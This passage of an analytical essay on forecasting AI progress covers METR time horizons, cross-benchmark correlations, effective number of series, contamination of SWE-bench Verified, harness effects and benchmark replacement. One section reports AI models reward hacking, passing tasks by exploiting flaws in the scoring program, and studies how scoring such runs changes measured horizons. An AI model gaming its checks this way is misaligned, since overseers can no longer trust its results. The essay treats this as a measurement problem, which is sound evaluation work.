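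METR added Opus 4.6 to its series on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the date on the paper, and its estimate after the March correction was 12 hours. This alone does not refute the sigmoid, since the lowest adjusted estimates for Opus 4.6 are close to the ceiling. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives its horizon as roughly 16 hours, about three times the highest possible ceiling. METR's measurements are noisy at that level, and it had changed its task suite since the data behind the sigmoid. Even so, the gap is large enough to make an early plateau at five hours very unlikely.

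The later readings don't fit METR's original exponential either. Doubling every seven months from o1's 39 minutes gives only about 3.5 hours by May 2026. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons had begun growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending.

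Ge and colleagues offer a second model that new data would take longer to contradict. It multiplies a sigmoid for AI models' basic abilities by a term that contains another sigmoid for reasoning, the newer technique of training models to work through problems step by step. Its inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 before levelling off. Newsroom America reports that METR found in its November update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This counts against a sudden plateau, although the update uses different tasks and a gradual slowdown would take longer to detect.

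### How to score runs that involve cheating

An analyst also has to decide what counts as a success. An AI model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with automated and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before scoring them.

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the top of the sampling interval for Opus 4.6 is about 13 times the bottom. The two higher figures are far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so their exact values mean little. But the scoring rule clearly affects whether the result is near the limit of the task suite or far beyond it.

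An example shows how the rule can have such a large effect. Suppose an AI model legitimately completes 30% of its runs at one task length, cheats in 40% and fails in 30%. Its success rate is 30% if the analyst counts cheating as failure, 50% if the analyst discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Opus 4.6's time horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80% imply a shallow curve of success rate against task length. If the model's curve has the same slope, then compared with counting cheating as failure, discarding those runs makes its time horizon about four times as long, and counting them as successes makes it about 17 times as long.

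How to score runs in which the model cheated depends on what is being estimated, so running every task a hundred more times would not settle it. A manager who wants to know how often an AI model will deliver usable work should count cheating as failure. A researcher who wants to know what the model could do without cheating can't tell from those runs whether an honest attempt would have succeeded. Discarding them amounts to assuming that the model would have succeeded about as often as it did in its other runs.

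### Faults that every reanalysis inherits

These comparisons can only measure sensitivity to choices that somebody has thought of. They also cannot reveal an error in the tasks, human times or scores that all the analyses use.

The human times are a likely source of such errors. Fithian notes that 29% of the tasks lack a valid human time and rely on an expert's estimate. Most of the longer tasks are in this group, according to METR's earlier note. If experts tend to overestimate how long these tasks take, every method will overstate the abilities of recent AI models and exaggerate the acceleration in 2025. SIMEX doesn't correct this bias, because METR's version assumes that estimates are too high as often as too low.

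Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people who supplied the human times are a very small and biased sample. A sample of unusually slow workers would make every time horizon too long. If they were slow by the same factor on all tasks, the growth rate would still be correct, but if the factor were larger on long tasks, the growth rate would be too high as well. Timing a different group of people on the same tasks could distinguish these cases, but refitting the curves cannot.

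The choice of tasks could distort measured growth more directly, if developers train models on gradable tasks or if the suite favours areas where progress is about to happen. METR says it mostly builds tasks that AI models cannot yet do but may manage within a year or two. Holding out whole task families doesn't test for either problem, since the held-out families come from the same suite.

OpenAI's figures suggest how much the choice of tasks can matter. Its agents' October success rates imply a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours on the company's own research tasks. The lowest of the alternative estimates for Opus 4.6 in METR's March note was 5 hours 9 minutes, based on private tasks and allowing for noise and occasional failures on easy tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the AI models, tasks and dates differ, but OpenAI's models were newer and still had a shorter horizon.

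METR's November update refitted the old results and also changed the tasks, which could expose problems that no reanalysis would. In its title, Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

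## Growth rates and correlations across benchmarks

A reanalysis reuses the tasks and human times of the original series, so forecasters also look for confirmation in other series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an April review from the research organisation RAND, lists such confirmation as a strength of trend extrapolation. The review gives growth in training compute, benchmark saturation and lengthening time horizons as examples of "independent trend lines", and argues that confidence should increase when the lines converge.

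How much agreement between trends should increase confidence depends on how independent the trends are. Suppose each of three trends has a 30% chance of pointing to a date that is far too early. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three do so is under 3%. If a single cause is behind all the faults, the chance is still 30%, so the agreement should not increase confidence.

The three lines in the RAND review are probably closer to the second case. Developers use the extra compute to train models that set records on benchmarks, and METR's time horizon summarizes scores on a set of tasks. If growth in compute slowed, all three lines would probably bend. Sarma and colleagues warn that trend extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

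### Differences in level and in growth

METR compared nine benchmarks in July 2025, ranging from programming and mathematics contests to video understanding and self-driving. To make the trends comparable, it converted the scores on each into time horizons. This required a human completion time for each task, which METR often had to estimate. Where only an overall score was available, METR used the time horizon at which its logistic formula would predict that score.

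Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take a person 10 minutes and the other half take 160 minutes. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, an AI model that scores 50% has a time horizon of 40 minutes, and one that scores 70% has a horizon of about 2.5 hours.

In mid-2025, the best AI models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, mathematics and scientific questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, but they were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

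The gap for computer use is a difference in level. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind, and that delay would stay constant if the growth rates were equal.

The self-driving time horizon grows more slowly, so it falls further behind each year. At 0.6 doublings a year, it lengthens by a factor of 2.3 in two years, while a time horizon that doubles every four months lengthens by a factor of 64.

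The slow growth in self-driving may partly reflect how people measure it. The horizon depends on how long the software can drive before a person has to take over, so it mostly measures reliability over many similar situations. METR says that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because they split into independent pieces. A long drive arguably splits in the same way. AI may also improve more slowly at physical tasks, which would matter a great deal for a forecast about work in general. A forecaster should decide whether to include self-driving in the ensemble based on what they are forecasting, not on whether it agrees with the other series.

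METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude are about ten doublings, which would take more than three years at one doubling every four months. In the July 2025 data, growth rates vary less across domains than time horizons do, but this evidence comes mainly from programming, mathematics and science, where developers have worked hard to improve performance. The choice of domains may also have left out domains with slower growth.

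### One acceleration in three metrics

If the series share causes, their growth rates may also change together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a change in four metrics: Epoch's capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and one made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which AI models write machine-learning code.

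The study fits eight curves to each metric. The simplest is a straight line, which already means exponential growth when the metric is the logarithm of the time horizon. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models. A third is either a single line or a line with one break, depending on the data. The remaining five bend upwards, ranging from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

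Epoch compared the curves with expanding-window tests. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicted the later results, then added one observation and repeated. The main measure was the prediction error over the following six months. Expanding windows test the shape of a trend better than leaving out one result at a time, because no later result helps to predict an earlier one. Epoch also checked whether removing a single observation, or a tenth of the data in some versions, changed which curve ranked first.

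Three of the metrics had accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted them best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted any one metric almost as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. One possible reason is that the benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions in recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

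The three accelerations are not independent findings. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, both of which are also in Epoch's capability index. Many of the same AI models appear in all the metrics. Epoch notes that the three accelerating metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks where it can't.

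The episode is also a real example of shared error. A forecaster who fitted straight lines to these three metrics before the first reasoning models would have underestimated progress on all three, even if the lines had shown very similar growth, because one change in how developers trained and ran their models affected every metric.

The next shared error could be in the other direction, with forecasts overestimating progress, and Epoch's comparison offers little help in predicting it. None of the eight curves levels off gradually. Only the two that use separate line segments could represent slower growth, and only after it had begun. These curves were a reasonable choice for a study of whether progress had accelerated.

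### How closely the scores move together

Epoch AI measured how far benchmarks agree by calculating rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks put AI models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so benchmarks in the same category agree only modestly more. Some of the correlations come from as few as five AI models.

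Other studies ask how many dimensions are needed to describe the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between AI models, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation peculiar to each. If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation ρ, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variance:

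(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the first component's share of the variance is 81%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found almost the same pattern in real data, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 and a first component that captured 79% of the variance. The data covered 96 model configurations on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. One model can appear in several configurations with different reasoning settings, so there were fewer than 96 separate models.

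Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 19 AI models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the much sparser data behind the capability index. The table compares their results. The shares are not strictly comparable because the second study used factor analysis and the others used principal components.

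| Study | AI models or configurations | Benchmarks | Variance captured by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | at least 8 scores each | from 2023 or later | about half |

Zhu's data and the data on 156 models both come from Artificial Analysis, so their similar results are not fully independent. Epoch had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar AI models, which could affect how strongly the benchmarks appear to correlate.

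Earlier work also found strong correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. Researchers agree less on how many further dimensions exist. According to Zhu, one group found three factors among 29 AI models, and another found eight among 60. The number depends heavily on the rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep.

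These analyses also don't measure growth rates, which are what a trend forecaster most wants to know. A correlation doesn't change when one set of scores is stretched or shifted, so it can't be used to infer levels or growth rates. Suppose two time horizons grow exponentially with release date, one doubling three times a year and the other 0.6 times. The correlation between their logarithms is exactly 1, although the first logarithm rises five times as fast. A high correlation therefore doesn't justify applying one benchmark's growth rate to another.

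### How improvement over time inflates correlations

AI models from 2019 do badly on nearly every benchmark, and models from 2025 do much better. Scores on two benchmarks will therefore correlate across that period even if the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Epoch warns about this effect in its own figures. Its METR data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while its data for another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, cover only models released since December 2024.

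The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on the range of release dates in the sample. Suppose scores on both benchmarks rise by one unit a year, and each AI model also deviates from the two trends by independent amounts with a variance of 0.5. If the release dates are spread evenly over six years, the trend contributes a variance of 3, and the correlation is 3/3.5, or 0.86. If they are spread evenly over one year, the trend contributes only 0.08, and the correlation falls to 0.14.

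Researchers can reduce this effect by fitting a trend to each benchmark and correlating the deviations from it. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the first factor. Removing it lowered the factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. (Zhu calculated these shares from a version with three factors, since with one factor the share would be 100% by definition.)

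Much of the correlation therefore remains. AI models that score unusually well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on others. This could be because models released in the same month differ in size or spending. Zhu describes an analysis of another leaderboard in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

Krakauer also analysed separate periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released in the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. He interprets the decline as a sign that developers had begun to specialise.

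The evidence for specialisation is weak because four models are too few to establish much about the correlations between four benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not confirm a second factor statistically. Ceiling effects are another possible explanation, because the later models scored close to the maximum on some of the older benchmarks. This left little variation in their scores, and small differences near a ceiling are mostly noise.

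After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and that the ten averaged −0.24. He takes such negative correlations as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but an average near this value would be expected even without such trade-offs. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so after its removal each model's five deviations must add up to nearly zero. If their variances are equal, their average correlation must then be close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

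Some pairs of benchmarks departed from that average. The remaining correlation was +0.59 between two benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science questions, and +0.53 between benchmarks of school arithmetic and short programming problems. This suggests that the benchmarks form groups, although 19 models are too few to describe the groups reliably.

### More than one dimension

A single factor can account for most of the variation and still miss something useful. Zhu tested this by predicting each benchmark from the other eleven, recalculating the factors each time without the benchmark being predicted. Three factors predicted the scores better than one, although the standard statistical tests had supported keeping only one. The advantage was small. It appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

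Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work. They did not form a separate factor, and they correlated with academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. This somewhat supports using academic benchmarks to rank AI models by their usefulness at work, although the four benchmarks are themselves only tests.

Epoch's second component was easier to interpret. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it fits common beliefs about Anthropic's priorities.

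A four-axis index from September 2026 extends Epoch's method to give each AI model separate scores for abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work with computer tools, and older question-answering benchmarks. It also puts several levels of human performance on the same axes. People with no special training do well at visual puzzles and badly at advanced science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale cannot represent both.

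The extra axes considerably improve predictions of held-out scores, but the data barely determine them. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. At first, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different axes. The analysts got stable axes by assuming that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last.

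The analysis had two solutions that explained the scores equally well. Six of ten runs led to one and four to the other. The solutions agreed on the axes but placed the human levels differently, which moved some forecast dates by months and others by years. In the majority solution, the best AI models have probably passed the average person at abstract reasoning, while in the minority solution they have not. The uncertainty within either solution doesn't include the difference between them, so a forecaster who ran the analysis only once could miss that difference.

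### A deep ability or many separate efforts

Correlations alone cannot explain why AI models improve on so many benchmarks at once. Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

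Psychologists have had a similar dispute for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence to explain this. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise if each test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor that statistically summarizes the correlations and one that causes them. Benchmark data provide good evidence that a general factor summarizes the scores, but both the deep and the contingent explanations predict this.

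The difference affects what a benchmark trend implies for the target. If one deep ability drives the scores, progress should carry over to tasks that no developer has trained for, including much real work, and the multiplier A in the coexchangeable model would be close to 1. If progress depends on separate efforts, A could be close to 1 for work that developers pay to improve and much lower for the rest.

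The history of AI contains examples of both narrow and general progress. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict text and improved at many language tasks that had previously required specialised systems. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on programming had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports this view, but such training might still generalise well to other tasks.

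The lack of acceleration on WeirdML would also fit the contingent view if it occurred because developers had not trained for the benchmark's unusual conditions. But the short record makes this uncertain, and lack of tool access could hold back even a model with strong general ability.

Epoch suggests testing models on a benchmark that measures something unusual that they have not seen in training. If scores on it closely followed the general dimension, this would favour the deep view. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the general trend seem more common than they are.

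Forecasts for different benchmarks could be wrong together in either world. In the deep world, the benchmarks depend on one underlying ability, so a limit on that ability would slow progress on all of them. In the contingent world, progress comes from many separate efforts that depend on the same investment. Epoch expects broad improvement to continue in that world only while developers can keep paying for it, so a fall in investment could slow progress even on benchmarks that test unrelated skills.

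### The effective number of series

The effective number of series is a way to express how much the dependence between forecasts reduces the value of averaging them. Suppose n forecasts of the same target have errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The first term in the square brackets comes from the individual errors and the second from the pairs. If there were m independent forecasts instead, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

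m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine series with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors therefore count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent series. Adding more series cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The limit comes from the shared error δ. If each series has the error δ + r_i, then

ρ = Var(δ)/(Var(δ) + Var(r))

The spread among forecasts leaves out the error they share, so their expected variance is only (1 − ρ)σ². Dividing the observed spread by the square root of the effective number therefore understates the standard error of their average. Suppose nine growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings a year. Treating them as independent gives their average a standard error of 0.8/√9, or 0.27. Replacing nine with the effective number, 1.8, raises it to 0.60, and also correcting the spread for the missing shared error raises it to 0.84.

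The table repeats the full calculation for other correlations, always with the same observed spread. It includes 41 series because Epoch's index uses 41 benchmarks.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 9 series | Effective number, 41 series | Standard error of the average, 9 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 41.0 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.41 |
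| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.41 |

The correlation is 0.5 when the truth is one more draw from the same distribution as the forecasts, as in the climate example. A higher correlation means the forecasts are closer to one another than to the truth.

The formula requires ρ to be the correlation between forecast errors. Zhu's published average of 0.79 describes how benchmark scores vary between AI models, and the correlation between forecast errors could be higher or lower. Using 0.79 for ρ would make 12 benchmarks count as about 1.2 independent ones, which could therefore be too many or too few.

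In the two-benchmark example, the scores had a correlation of 0.86 over six years, mostly because both sets of scores were rising. If the forecaster had predicted both trends correctly, the remaining errors would have been independent, and the two series would have counted as two separate observations. Two benchmarks may also have a low correlation because they rank a given year's models quite differently. Even then, if both trends depend on growth in compute, a slowdown in that growth would make both forecasts too high.

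Removing the time trend from the scores helps with the first problem but not the second. The deviations from the trend show which AI models are unusually good for their date. But a growth forecast goes wrong when the trend itself changes, and removing the trend can easily hide a change that affects every model after a certain date.

A forecaster also can't simply use Krakauer's "effective dimensionality" as the number of independent series, because it measures how evenly the variance is divided between components. When every pair of the n series has the same correlation ρ, it reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²). Nine series with a correlation of 0.5 would have an effective dimensionality of 3.0, but their average would be only as precise as an average of 1.8 independent series.

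Past forecast errors are a better source for ρ. Epoch's expanding-window tests produced errors for four metrics at many dates, and the correlation of those errors across metrics would be much closer to the ρ in the formula. But the time between the first test date and the study's publication covers only four separate six-month periods for METR's time horizon and two for WeirdML. The arrival of reasoning models suggests that the errors of the three accelerating metrics are positively correlated, but one episode is not enough to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

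A forecaster can still make an ensemble more independent by choosing series whose errors are likely to have different causes. Suppose an ensemble has eight coding series, whose errors correlate with each other at 0.8, and a ninth series from another domain, whose errors correlate with theirs at only 0.2. A plain average of all nine is equivalent to 1.4 independent series. Giving the ninth series as much weight as the eight coding series together raises this to 1.8. The calculation assumes that all nine are equally good forecasts of the same target. If the ninth series measures self-driving and the target is software engineering, its errors may have different causes, but its growth rate may also have little to do with the target.

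## How benchmarks are chosen, scored and replaced

To pick series whose errors have different causes, a forecaster has to know the causes, many of which come from how people make and use benchmarks. Benchmark builders choose the tasks, model developers choose which benchmarks to train for, and evaluators choose how to run a benchmark and when to drop it. If these choices give a forecaster reason to expect faster growth on one benchmark than on another, the two are not exchangeable. Some of the choices also push most series in the same direction, which adds to the shared error.

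### Which tasks become benchmarks

Benchmark builders favour tasks that a program can check. These tasks also suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer rewards the attempts that pass. Forecasts of real work based on these benchmarks are therefore probably too high, but the size of the error is unknown because there are few long series of scores on tasks judged by people.

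Builders also tend to pick domains where progress is likely soon. Suppose time horizons double once a year in half of all domains and three times a year in the other half, an average of two doublings a year. If builders create lasting series for 75% of the fast domains and 25% of the slow ones, the average across those series is 2.5 doublings a year. The standard deviation also falls from 1.0 to 0.87, so the selected series show less spread even though their average is too high.

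### Tests built around current weaknesses

Some benchmark builders look for tasks that people find easy and AI models find hard. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of the puzzles, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models.

Such a low starting point leaves room for very fast growth. If benchmark builders choose a domain because AI is unusually weak there, later progress is partly catching up, and a forecaster who applies the same growth rate to other work will probably overestimate how fast AI will improve at it.

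Removing the questions a model answers correctly can make the model appear to improve later even if it has not changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the benchmark's builder keeps the 500 or so that it gets wrong. The model starts with a score of zero, but the same model will score about 50% if the builder runs it again. The builder can avoid this by taking the starting score from a new run instead of the runs used for filtering.

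Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit behind their capability index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. If so, the first model to do well on such a benchmark would get too high an index value until further results corrected the difficulty estimate.

### Training towards a known test

Developers can raise a score by training on similar tasks, which may also improve the model's performance on real work. Training on the test's own answers, called contamination, can also raise the score and often happens by accident. Either can bias a trend, in a way that depends on timing. If contamination adds the same amount to every model's measured capability, the trend's level is too high but its growth rate is right. If the answers spread across the web and later models see more of them, the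 trend is too steep.

The effect can be hard to isolate, as in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features missing from the description.

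The benchmark was also contaminated. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

These faults bias the trend in opposite directions. About 82 problems are flawed, so if none of them were solvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On the logit scale, which underlies the capability index, that gain is 0.35 if the ceiling is 100% and 1.25 if it is 83.6%. A forecaster who ignored a ceiling of 83.6% would underestimate the rate of progress by a factor of 3.6. But if memorised fixes produced some of the gain, actual progress was smaller than either figure suggests.

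OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found contamination rarer and less severe. Its audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI also competes on these tests, which is a reason to want an outside check. Epoch AI did its own review and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

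### The software around the model

A harness is the software that gives an AI model its tasks and determines what information the model keeps between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores under two harnesses for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

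Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

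A series that mixes scores from different harnesses can show a large false jump. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, the gain was 55 points, and the change of harness added another 37. The older model could also have scored higher with other software. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), similar settings tripled that model's score.

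Harness changes can be less visible. Epoch AI "significantly upgraded" the software for its SWE-bench Verified runs in February 2026, so a forecaster needs to know which version produced each score. Such upgrades usually raise scores. If evaluators make them on many benchmarks in the same year, scores can accelerate together, although part of that acceleration may be real if users get the same software.

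### Saturation and replacement

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. In the formula behind the capability index, the same small gain in capability raises a benchmark score about five times as much at 50% as at 95%. If evaluators replace a test on which models score 95% with one on which they score 50%, the average yearly gain in points will rise even if the pace of AI progress has not changed.

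Replacing benchmarks also makes past forecast errors less useful. An AI forecaster who learns that benchmarks overstated progress in 2023 cannot assume the same error in 2026, when most of the benchmarks may be different.

A capability index handles ceilings better, but it requires scores from models tested on both old and new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about one-fifth of the possible combinations. Old models that all score near zero on a new benchmark provide little information about it, as do new models that all score near 100% on an old one, so the scale depends heavily on models between these extremes.

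### One artefact behind two accelerations

Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. An essay from August 2026 argues that both accelerations may come from the same kind of measurement artefact, because benchmarks develop alongside the models they test.

The argument for the index starts in 2024, when benchmark builders produced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning as developers turned to reasoning. These tests separate recent models more sharply than older tests do. In the essay's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The ratio is about 2 without regularisation, a penalty that Epoch uses to prevent extreme estimates.

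Steeper slopes alone do not create a false acceleration, because the index adjusts for them. But the index will overstate recent progress if it underestimates the slopes of the new tests. It could also mislead if the new tests measure a different mixture of skills. If more of them test reasoning, the index would measure something closer to reasoning just as developers were concentrating on that skill.

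METR's case needs a separate explanation because METR runs its models on one suite. The suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, and according to the essay, success on the longer tasks is more sensitive to ability. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, improving its reliability on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate from 35% to 60%. A steady improvement in reliability could then look like an acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks.

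#### How much the artefact could explain

A rough calculation bounds the effect of underestimated slopes on the index. Suppose the new benchmarks are twice as steep as the old ones, but the index treats them as only 1.5 times as steep. It would then overstate recent growth, relative to earlier growth, by about a third. Correcting for this would cut the acceleration from 90% to about 40%.

The correction is probably too large, because slopes estimated without a penalty can be far too steep. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that if every tested model above some ability level passes a question and every model below it fails, a steeper slope always fits better, so the estimate increases without limit. Such a split is more likely when few models have taken the test.

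A changing mixture of skills is harder to rule out. As the essay points out, this artefact would explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration, but WeirdML's unusual test conditions would also explain it.

The timing suggests that reasoning models did not cause the whole acceleration. The estimated break in the index came in April 2024, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September, according to Epoch AI. Non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster. In Ho and colleagues' original index, the best non-reasoning model's score rose by 0.21 units in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 0.28 in the next eight months, to GPT-4.5. Three models are not much evidence, and the date of a break is always uncertain. The pattern could reflect a distorted scale, but developers were also using more reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI lists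 among the changes that came with reasoning models.

The best reply to the essay comes from METR's data. Time horizons took 21 months to grow tenfold from GPT-4 to o1, but only about 12 months to grow another eightfold, to Claude Opus 4.5. If models had improved at a constant rate, horizons should have grown quickly between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and more slowly afterwards, because Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises within that range. Uneven difficulty therefore strengthens the case that the acceleration on METR's tasks is real, unless the human times for the longest tasks are badly wrong.

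Even so, both accelerations could partly reflect the emphasis on reasoning and programming in recent benchmarks. A more direct check would refit the index using, for each model, only the benchmarks that existed before its release. The essay's author expects this to weaken the acceleration only mildly. The check would be limited because scores on older benchmarks are often too close to the ceiling to measure recent progress well.

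### Linking two versions of a suite

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite shows how much revising a benchmark can change the measured growth rate. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days to 131. Measured growth was thus 26% faster with the new suite, a difference not much smaller than the 40% acceleration in dispute.

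METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It published time horizons on both suites for seven models.

| AI model | Original suite (minutes) | Revised suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
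| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Linking means using such common models to put the scores from both versions on one scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. Costa's estimate of b from seven systems is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that value, a tenfold difference between two models on the old suite becomes a 16-fold difference on the new one, and measured growth is 21% faster.

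The method treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them pull the estimated slope towards zero, and errors common to both versions pull it towards 1, so the true slope could well be steeper.

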